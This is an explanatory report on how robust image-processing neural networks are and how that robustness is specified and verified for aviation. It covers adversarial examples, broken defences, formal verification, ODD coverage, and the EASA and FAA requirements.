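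They also tested whether random noise helps in training. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training it with random noise of the same size on every pixel lowered this only to 86.2%, while training it on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%. Adversarial training is still the main defence.

Adversarial examples for one network often fool others. Images that Szegedy and colleagues had altered to fool the digit classifier also caused a 20.3% error rate in a smaller network, although random noise about one and a half times as strong caused no errors. Aircraft makers often guard against design errors by comparing the outputs of computers that different teams have built, but two separately trained networks may well fail on the same input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single, almost invisible patterns that, when added to natural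 images, make a network misclassify most of them. The same pattern often fools other networks too, and a test engineer would not have listed it as an influence quantity.

Ordinary test images rarely reveal these failures, perhaps because they vary in so few ways. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph has 3,072 input numbers, but by one measure the photographs in a category vary in only about 10 independent directions. They also adjusted random noise until an ordinary network assigned it to a category with over 90% confidence. By the same measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 directions. Noise already varies in every direction, so the figure is presumably so high because the noise had to change very little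 to make the network confident.

### Broken defences

Many published defences later turned out not to work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the information that attack programs use. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value before the network receives it, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so an attack program cannot calculate whether to raise or lower that pixel's value. The adversarial examples still exist, and a program that works around the rounding can find them.

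By 2020, researchers knew that they should test their own defences with attacks designed specifically to break them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen defences, most of which had inventors who had tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that such attacks cannot be automated.

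That conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants a standard test like IEC's radio test, because technicians can measure a radio field beforehand but have no comparable way to measure the strength of an attack. Researchers began using a checklist of five signs that a defence is merely hiding gradient information, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence can hide this information without displaying all five signs.

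The closest thing to a standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank networks and excludes some kinds of defence because a fixed test is less reliable for them. In late 2020, the best network on its main list classified 65.87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Four published defences scored between 0% and 1.35%.

### Where robust accuracy stands

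Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The newest dated from 2024. These are the results for the most robust network in each test:

| Images and permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
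| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the range from black to white. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to changes of this size. The one that Salvatore and colleagues used classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and none under attack. The best robust networks do much better, but they still get a quarter of the easiest set wrong under attack. They also lose some accuracy on unaltered images, and adversarial training doesn't protect well against kinds of perturbation that it did not include, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out.

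More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 test by training on 300 million artificial images. Extrapolating from a series of smaller networks, they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years. In a small trial, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original label. Some of the remaining errors therefore occur because the perturbation set allows changes that alter what such a small picture shows.

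These accuracies under attack are only upper bounds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows how much they can depend on the choice of attack when only a few pixels are changed. In tests on CIFAR-10 networks, a new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an established one failed, but failed in 263 where the established one succeeded. A laboratory using either attack alone would have passed hundreds of images that the other could break.

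### Natural changes

Networks also fail under changes that aren't meant to cause harm, such as the rescaled signals in the space application from the first section. These failures matter even if attacks are ruled out, as an engineer might do by arguing that nobody is attacking the camera on a tractor and that OIML's tolerances for scales don't cover fraud either.

The best-known study of such changes in images is *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They applied 15 kinds of change, including motion blur, snow, fog, sensor noise and heavy compression, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used five levels of severity for each kind, which made 75 altered versions of every image. They used no information about the network to make the changes. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, classified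 about 76% of the original images correctly but only about 39% of the altered ones. Its accuracy was about 68% under changes in brightness and about 32% under snow.

The snow and fog were computer-generated, and people would also struggle with the most severe versions, so these figures do not predict how often a real camera system would fail in winter. Newer networks trained on far more images also lose much less accuracy. However, the results show that a high score on clean images is weak evidence of good performance in snow, even though snow is not a worst case.

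### Code coverage

Avionics engineers also judge whether they have tested enough by measuring how much of the program their tests have executed. RTCA's DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires this. If some code never runs in any test, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if a program sounds a warning when the wheels are up and the aircraft is below 500 feet, the engineers need a test in which both conditions are true, one in which only the first is true and one in which only the second is true.

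These test procedures work because programmers write the behaviour into the code. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by aircraft makers, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others, explains that existing assurance processes need explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace to the source code. A neural network's behaviour is in its weights, and its code just multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU step in the same order for every input.

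Two tests are enough for complete coverage of the small network in the first section. The input (0.5, 0.2) makes $x_1 - x_2$ positive and (0.2, 0.5) makes it negative, so together they run every line and produce both outcomes of the ReLU step. The same two tests would still give 100% coverage if training had produced a weight of 1,000 instead of 1, and even an untrained network with random weights could reach 100% coverage.

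Some researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network instead. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed measuring the share of units that at least one test activates. But a network with 1,000 ReLU units can have up to $2^{1000}$ combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own linear formula. A few tests may activate every unit while reaching only a few of those combinations. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that test sets designed to increase this kind of coverage detected fewer defects.

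## What would a sensitivity requirement for a network have to state?

OIML's limits for a scale list the influence quantities, a range for each and a permitted change in the reading. A requirement for a network needs the same three parts, with the disturbances expressed as changes to pixels or other input numbers. It also has to define the inputs around which the limit applies, because a network's output can be steady around one image and erratic around the next. Since there is no standard test, the requirement must specify what evidence is good enough and what happens if the network falls short.

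### A specimen requirement

Suppose a small aircraft has a forward-facing camera, and a network estimates from each image how many metres the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The requirement below is an invented example.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Images from this camera model on daylight approaches to dry, paved runways, 500 to 3,000 m from the runway, within 50 m of the centreline, with visibility above 5 km |
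| Perturbation set | Any combination of: contrast multiplied by 0.8 to 1.2; brightness raised or lowered by up to 0.05; blur with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 pixels; camera rotated by up to 0.2° about any axis; a further change of up to 0.004 in each pixel |
| Tolerance | The estimate changes by at most 2 m |
| Required response | If the aircraft moves 5 m sideways, the estimate moves 3 to 7 m in the same direction |
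| Evidence | A proof from a sound verifier for each image in a random sample, with enough images to show with 95% confidence that the tolerance holds for at least 99% of covered inputs; an unfinished proof counts as a failure |
| Failure | In testing: retrain and repeat all tests, or exclude the conditions concerned. In flight, outside the covered conditions: withhold the estimate and alert the pilot |

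The tolerance depends on how the estimate will be used. If the landing system as a whole may be off by 5 m, and wind and steering account for 2 m of that, the network may be off by 3 m. The specimen allows 2 m for the effect of disturbances, which leaves 1 m for the network's error on undisturbed images. Engineers need a separate accuracy requirement for that 1 m, because a network whose estimate is always 10 m too far to the left could still meet a limit on how much the estimate changes.

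The rotation limit and the required response are hard to satisfy together. Suppose the aircraft is 1,000 m from the near end of a runway 2,000 m long, and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. Rotating the camera by 0.2° shifts the whole runway by about 3.5 pixels in the image. Moving the aircraft 3.5 m sideways also shifts the near end by 3.5 pixels, but it shifts the far end, which is three times as far away, by only 1.2 pixels. The network should respond to the movement but not the rotation, and the main clue is a difference of about two pixels at the far end of the runway, which the permitted blur partly obscures. Anyone writing a real requirement would have to check that some network could meet all of its limits at once.

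Testing 299 randomly chosen images without a failure would be enough evidence, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The images should come from different landings, because successive frames of one approach are nearly identical. Even then, the 1% of images on which the network might still fail could all come from the same airport.

If a scale fails at some temperatures, its maker can easily exclude them by printing a narrower temperature range on it. Excluding conditions for the landing camera works only if something on board can recognise them. A practical rule could therefore prohibit landing in rain, but not landing when the camera sees "images like the four that failed".

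### The four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The closest thing to an official vocabulary for such requirements is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a standard on applying mathematical proof techniques to networks. Its number is 24029-2. It defines four properties, each with a criterion, which is the rule for judging whether the network has the property:

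| Property | Meaning | What the criterion has to define | Example for the landing camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same as the inputs vary | The domain, the possible outputs and the expected property | A "runway visible" label survives every permitted blur |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies as the inputs vary | The domain and the thresholds | The estimate changes by at most 2 m |
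| Relevance | Which inputs affect the output most, in order | The domain and the expected order, or a method for judging it | Pixels on the runway's edges matter more than pixels in the sky |
| Reachability | Which states a system controlled by the network can get into over many steps | The starting states and, if the environment is random, a probability | From any covered starting position, the aircraft never lands beside the runway |

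ISO/IEC recommends stability for decisions such as classification and considers sensitivity especially suitable for networks that output a quantity. It leaves the thresholds to the developer. Relevance is the least settled of the four because experts can disagree about which order is acceptable, and ISO/IEC suggests they could vote. Reachability is closest to what passengers care about. One bad estimate may do no harm if the next one corrects it, while ten in a row could steer the aircraft off the pavement. But a proof of reachability also depends on a model of how the aircraft and the wind behave.

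The 2022 ISO/IEC draft explained sensitivity as responding to a change in the input when that change is informative, but a note in the published version reverses this, describing a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the change is informative. The reversal is probably an editing error, but it obscures the only place where the standard's definitions mention changes that a network should respond to.

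All four criteria apply to a domain, which ISO/IEC defines as a set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment. In one of its examples, a face recognition system handles faces at least 40 pixels wide and high, usually with more than 70% of the face visible. The attributes should have limits, and developers can use them to generate new inputs from existing ones, for example by rotating an image. The same attributes can therefore describe both the inputs covered and the perturbation set. A stability criterion has to hold throughout the domain, not just on a set of test examples.

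When a network is part of a larger product, its domain has to be defined separately from the product's. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from those of its machine-learning component, and uses "operational design domain" (ODD) only for the component. The ODD has to be more detailed than the system's operating conditions and include how often different values occur as well as their ranges. There is no official method for deriving the ODD from those conditions.

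### Disturbances with a formula

A perturbation set that lets every pixel change independently by up to $\varepsilon$ is convenient because a verifier can take each pixel's range directly as input. It suits sensor noise but little else. A change in contrast and brightness has only two parameters, a factor $a$ and a shift $b$, however many pixels the image has. The pixel-by-pixel set, by contrast, also contains the speckled patterns mentioned in the first section, and a network could fail on those and still be safe in practice.

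*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) describes a way around this. The developer places an extra layer in front of the network $f$ that computes the altered image from the parameters:

$$g(a, b) = f(a\,x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, and the layer adds $b$ to every pixel. The combined network $g$ has two inputs instead of thousands, and an ordinary verifier can check it over the permitted ranges of $a$ and $b$. The method also covers rotation and changes in hue, saturation and lightness. *DeepCert* (2021) similarly used an existing verifier to check image classifiers against blur.

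Camera motion is harder because it moves every pixel's content. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect exactly for flat scenes, such as a runway or a road sign. If the camera turns sideways by an angle $\theta$, the pixel at the centre of the image shows what was previously $F\tan\theta$ pixels away, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1° turn moves this content about 17 pixels. In their example, one pixel on a stop sign goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns 10°.

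To bound such a pixel's value, a program calculates it at several angles and fits straight lines above and below the resulting curve. It then uses the fastest rate at which the value can change to shift the lines until the curve cannot cross them between those angles. A scale's error between two test temperatures can be bounded in a similar way, using physics instead of camera geometry. The geometry limits only how the image changes, so a verifier still has to work out how the network responds.

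Few networks did well. A digit classifier provably kept its label on 76% of test images for turns of up to 1°, 25% for turns of up to 5° and none for turns of up to 10°. For traffic-sign networks, the team could not certify any image against turns of up to 5° or movements of up to a metre. The team's most realistic case was a network that decides whether a runway is visible, which was not trained to be robust. They certified 16% of its images against movements of 10 cm and 1% against rotations of 1°. These figures may be pessimistic, because the space between the lines also contains images that no camera movement produces.

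Even with a formula this exact, whoever writes the requirement still has decisions to make, such as how to fill in missing parts of the image. Turning the camera brings scenery into view at the edge that the original photograph does not show. For turns of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they filled it with a mirror image of the picture.

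Scenes that aren't flat are harder still. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a test of indoor camera motion based on detailed three-dimensional scans. The permitted movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and a four-thousandth of a degree, less than an ordinary camera mount would move when someone closed a door. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), exact guarantees for systems steered by images are so difficult that many researchers settle for probabilistic or approximate ones.

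### A requirement from an industrial project

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, report on a requirement that engineers wrote for a real product, an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems. The network receives two small infrared images of the same place, taken one after the other, and returns a score. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system raises an alarm. A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, but the lens smears its heat over a square of 5 by 5 pixels, and the smear differs slightly from one sensor to the next because of manufacturing tolerances. The requirement is that the network detects the fire anyway:

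$$f\big(b + I\,\psi(u, v, \sigma)\big) \ge \tau \quad \text{for all } u, v \in [-0.5,\ 0.5],\ \sigma \in \Sigma,\ I \in [I_0, I_1]$$

Here $b$ is a recorded background without a fire, and the blur function $\psi$ gives the heat pattern the fire adds to the second image. The fire has intensity $I$ and position $(u, v)$ within the central pixel. The width of the blur is $\sigma$, and $\Sigma$ is the range of widths that manufacturing allows. The input has 1,250 numbers, but the perturbation set has only four parameters.

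Nearly every number in this requirement comes from outside the proof. The engineers set $\tau$ from the permitted rate of false alarms on recorded flights. They found the minimum intensity $I_0$ in simulations, and the maximum $I_1$ reflects the sensor's limits. OIML would set these numbers the same way.

The sensor's manufacturer supplied the blur function, but it contains operations that verifiers cannot process. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate it and proved the property for the two networks together. The second network's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise on all training and validation examples. Nobody has proved that the errors stay below the noise between those examples, and the team lists that proof as future work.

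The verifier proved the property for 548 of 2,011 backgrounds, found a counterexample for 212 and reached its four-hour limit on the other 1,251. The pass rate is therefore 27% if unfinished proofs count as failures and 89% if they count as passes. A requirement would mean little unless it stated beforehand how to count unfinished proofs.

### Disturbances without a formula

Engineers can write a simple formula for uniform fog, in which each point in the scene fades towards grey with distance. To use it, they need the distance to every point in the image, and the formula does not cover drifting patches or the glow around headlights. Dirt on a lens can have any shape, thickness and position. Local robustness concerns changes to an existing image, so it does not apply to a new kind of vehicle, which has no familiar original to compare with.

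One alternative is to learn the perturbation set from examples, as Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed. They trained a generator $G$, a network that takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ and returns an altered version of the image. The perturbation set is then everything the generator can produce while $z$ stays within a chosen size $r$:

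$$S(x) = \{\,G(x, z) : \|z\| \le r\,\}$$

They used such sets to train classifiers with robustness certificates against image corruptions and changes in lighting. The certificate covers only the images the generator produces, which may not include the fog that occurs next winter. Engineers can check whether the generator reproduces real photographs it has not seen, but this is ordinary testing and can miss cases. The wildfire team could compare its imitation with the manufacturer's function at any point, whereas a model of fog can only be compared with photographs.

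For many of these disturbances, the practical choices are to test a large sample without claiming a proof, or to exclude the condition from the ODD and build a detector for it. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's camera software concerns an alleged failure of this kind of detection.

### Networks that ignore real changes

A requirement that only limits changes in the output favors networks that ignore changes in the input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a perturbation a nuisance if the correct label stays the same and semantic if the correct label changes. They showed that networks can also ignore semantic perturbations.

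The experiment used an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns a photograph into a list with as many numbers as the photograph has pixel values. The first 1,000 are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and the classifier uses only these to choose a label. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to get an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. A similar attack worked on a standard network that cannot run backwards. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary training rewards a network for finding some features that predict the label, but not for using the others as well. These images are artificial, so the experiment does not show how often a camera would produce one.

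Proving robustness can make this problem worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. At that radius, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which is enough to fade one stroke and add another. The team altered 100 digits within this limit and asked people to label the results. People's labels changed for 37% of the digits when an automated method made the alterations, and for 88% when they were made by hand. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones, because it had kept the original labels, as its certificate guaranteed, after the alterations had made them wrong.

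A smaller radius would help, but it would also exclude harmless changes such as a brighter background. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a better measure of distance, under which images with the same correct label are always closer together than images with different labels, is as hard as the original task. Anyone who had such a measure could store one labelled example of each digit and classify every new image perfectly by picking the nearest. Engineers therefore can't expect a general formula for irrelevant changes and have to list the particular changes they know to be irrelevant.

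A sensitivity requirement also has to list some changes that the network must respond to. The wildfire team checked whether the score stays at or above its original value when a fire grows up to twice as intense. The verifier settled all 2,011 cases within about five minutes each and proved the property for 56% of them. In the other 44%, some increase in intensity lowered the score. But a network that gave every image the same score would pass this test, because the property does not require the score to rise. The specimen requirement for the landing camera avoids this by requiring the estimate to move by at least 3 m when the aircraft moves by 5 m.

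### From test images to a whole domain

The wildfire detector's 548 proofs cover every permitted position, blur and intensity of a fire, but only against 548 particular backgrounds, and the next flight will be over different ground. Statistical methods can extend results on a random sample to a claim about most backgrounds, as the specimen does for landing images. A proof for all backgrounds would have to use regions around the examples that together cover the whole domain.

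Whether proofs can feasibly cover the whole input space depends on the number of inputs. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and each proof covers a radius of 0.05, so that ten regions span the range of one input. Covering the whole space takes $10^5$ proofs for five inputs and $10^{784}$ for the 784 pixels of a small digit image. Most possible images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody has an exact description of the ones that matter.

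Some researchers therefore divide the ODD into cells instead, using variables such as altitude or time of day. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They used five variables:

| Variable | Intervals or values |
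|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 |
| Own rate of climb | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate of climb | 32 |
| Seconds until closest approach | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 |

Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 cells. The team reduced them to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the previous advice. It then removed encounters that could not lead to a near-collision. For example, an aircraft climbing at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 533 feet in ten seconds. If the closest approach is ten seconds away and a gap below 100 feet counts as a near-collision, any altitude difference above about 633 feet is safe. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells, and 1.97 million existing simulation records fell in 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

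Most of the reduction came from dropping two variables, which narrows the claim. Full coverage of the 76,416 cells would not show how the system behaves when the intruder is climbing, or whether the system's behaviour depends on its previous advice. Removing aircraft that are moving apart is also debatable, because the system might create a danger by wrongly telling one of them to turn back towards the other.

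A cell counts as covered once a single record falls inside it. Stefani and colleagues stress that this shows only that someone has tested the region, not that the system behaves correctly there. They also review other approaches, including one that samples conditions according to how often they occur in operation. This saves effort but can't support a claim of complete coverage. Another approach draws the smallest convex shape around all the test data, but that shape can hide large empty areas.

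The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten intervals each, a modest description of the conditions for a landing camera, give ten billion cells. At one test per second, testing each cell once would take over 300 years.

A cell is also harder to verify when the network's input is a camera image. The five variables in the collision-avoidance example describe the encounter directly, so if a network takes them as its inputs, a verifier can in principle cover a whole cell with one proof. A cell for a landing camera might specify the sun's height, the distance to the runway and the visibility, but countless different images fit that description. To prove anything about all of them, engineers would need a formula that turns those conditions into pixels.

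## What do regulators and standards ask for now?

Regulators increasingly expect developers to show that a network is robust, but they mostly let the developer decide how robust it needs to be. None of the rules and standards below sets a general limit on a network's sensitivity comparable to OIML's 5 g limit for a scale in a radio field. The most detailed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in the EU.

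### EASA's objectives for neural networks

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person as a team. EASA states each demand as an "objective" and usually adds an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the evidence it expects to accept. Objectives LM-02, LM-11, LM-12 and LM-13 deal with stability and robustness.

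Under LM-02, the applicant, usually the maker, chooses metrics for the network's stability and robustness and an acceptable level for each. EASA says these levels generally depend on the use case, and that the disturbances in a stability metric should be representative of the ODD. For the landing camera in the previous section, the metric could be the change in the position estimate, with an acceptable level of 2 m. The applicant also has to confirm that the network doesn't keep learning in service, because EASA does not currently accept systems that do.

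LM-11 concerns the training process. The applicant has to analyse how much the resulting network changes if some training examples are replaced or mislabelled, or if training starts from different random weights. For example, engineers could train the landing network ten times from different starting weights and compare the results. This would show whether training is repeatable, but a repeatable process can still produce a network that is too sensitive every time.

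LM-12 comes closest to a sensitivity limit. The applicant must verify that the trained network is stable throughout the ODD, despite expected disturbances such as sensor noise. EASA expects the evidence to consist of "verification cases" that include normal conditions, edge cases (at one limit of the ODD) and corner cases (at several limits at once). A test campaign could therefore satisfy LM-12. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA suggests in related objectives dividing the ODD into cells, as in the VerticalCAS example, and checking the amount of data and the network's stability in each.

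LM-13 covers adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for a camera, and inputs outside the expected range. It also calls for "adversarial" test cases, which EASA defines broadly as cases that don't follow from the requirements but could still disrupt the network. EASA expects formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to be a promising way to meet this objective, but notes that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

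EASA's main suggestion for using these methods under LM-13 is to have an optimisation program search for inputs that make the network fail, then retrain the network on them. This treats a verifier mainly as a source of difficult test cases. EASA does not say how many local proofs would be enough if the search found no failures, or how to count unfinished proofs. Its remark about local evaluations may also need updating, since 2026 work by Athavale and colleagues and by Fukuda and colleagues addresses verifying global robustness.

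Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness checks on the version of the network that will run on the aircraft. The anticipated evidence for IMP-10 covers bad weather and unfamiliar inputs but does not mention adversarial cases again.

### What the missing number means

Under LM-02, one maker of landing cameras could promise that the estimate moves by at most 2 m under changes in brightness, blur and camera angle, while another could promise at most 10 m under slight sensor noise. EASA would have to judge each promise against the rest of the landing system, because the concept paper contains no figure that would rule out the weaker one.

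Makers can choose the tolerance, but EASA wants the network's measured performance fed back into the safety assessment of the whole system, so another part of the system has to make up for a loose tolerance. IEC and RTCA also leave the tolerance to others, as is normal in engineering, but they supply a standard test procedure. EASA specifies neither the size of the disturbances nor how to measure their effect, so two makers that both report "stable within 2 m" may have done very different tests.

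One of EASA's objectives does ask for a bound. Under LM-04, the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning limits on how much worse the network performs on new inputs than on its training data. EASA gives this textbook formula for the gap $G$ between the two error rates:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures how complex a pattern this type of network can fit, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the bound is wrong. Suppose $N$ is ten million, $\delta$ is 5% and $d$ is one million, which is not large for a modern network. The bound is then about 0.55, so a network with a 2% error rate in training could have a 57% error rate in service. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable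 amount of training data. As an alternative, it points to bounds based on a separate test set, which do not depend on the network's complexity. By a standard formula, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

Even a tight bound of this kind gives little information about sensitivity, because it concerns the average error on ordinary inputs. The digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues fooled also did well on ordinary inputs.

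### When the guidance becomes binding

The concept paper is not law, but EASA can make its objectives binding for a particular project. It did this for small aeroplanes in April 2022, after companies proposed equipment containing neural networks. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a requirement the agency adds when its existing rules do not cover a new technology. Applicants must show that they meet every applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue. EASA justified the condition by saying that existing rules did not adequately cover explainability and ethics. It did not list robustness as a gap, presumably because the general rules already require equipment to work safely in its intended conditions.

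Aviation assurance levels set how rigorous the evidence for a component has to be, from level A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from aerospace companies, quotes EASA as saying that it will initially accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B. Under this policy, a robustness certificate, however strong, would not currently get a network into the most critical functions.

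### EASA's newer proposals

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first formal proposal for AI rules. Its full title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to "detailed specifications", acceptable means of compliance and guidance on AI trustworthiness. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation was to last three months and a second proposal was due in 2026. The consultation closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (10 September 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

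The first proposal is a general framework for all of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the second will link this framework to the existing aviation regulations. EASA's rulemaking plan lists many of these regulations, including the rules on pilot licensing, air traffic management, airports and drone airspace.

The main effect of EASA's NPA 2025-07 on robustness evidence could be a firmer legal status. An applicant who follows one of EASA's acceptable means of compliance can expect the agency to accept the result, while an applicant who uses another method has to show that it meets the same rule. If the final text listed proofs from a sound verifier as an acceptable means, applicants would know before starting that such proofs counted. In its summary, EASA says the proposal should maintain the current level of safety but mentions neither formal methods nor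 numerical limits on sensitivity.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The three main additions are reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge; and Level 3 systems, which can operate with a person present remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). Including Level 3 makes robustness more important, since there may be nobody on board to notice a bad output. It also makes ISO/IEC's reachability property more relevant.

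mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which covers the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports two ideas that could affect how much evidence EASA requires. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty. It also proposes that a system could qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it makes flying safer overall, unless its failure would be catastrophic. The system's maker could then submit less evidence, even if the network was no less sensitive.

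EASA has announced a wider scope and a firmer legal basis, but no change to the objectives on stability and robustness. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing as part of the evidence for an AI system. It suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, but does not suggest a pass mark.

### The FAA's approach

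The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The agency plans to learn from individual projects before writing general rules, and to start with less critical functions. Like EASA, it is beginning with networks whose weights stay fixed in service.

The FAA handles new questions through issue papers, in which it and an applicant agree on how the applicant will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Because the pilot makes the decision, the function is at assurance level D, the lowest at which a failure has any effect on safety. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and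 the FAA approved the issue paper. The FAA did not relax its demands on the network just because it was one part of a larger system.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. These are precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, level of confidence, completeness of the data, and sensitivity. The FAA defines sensitivity as the change in the output with respect to a perturbation of the input, which is essentially the quantity that a Lipschitz constant bounds. However, the FAA also leaves the limit to the applicant, and its definition doesn't specify whether an average over random disturbances is enough or the applicant has to find the worst case. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the average and the worst case differed by a factor of about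 100.

### The joint standard

EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C as a way to show that conventional aircraft software is safe, so manufacturers don't have to satisfy each agency separately. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and the US body SAE has been working since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date for publishing the standard. By June 2026, the date in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) was December 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reports that the committee has released a seventh draft for open consultation. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information in June 2027. Bezzecchi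 and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

EASA is mainly concerned that the standard will arrive too late to support the agency's new rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and includes too little on evaluating the finished one.

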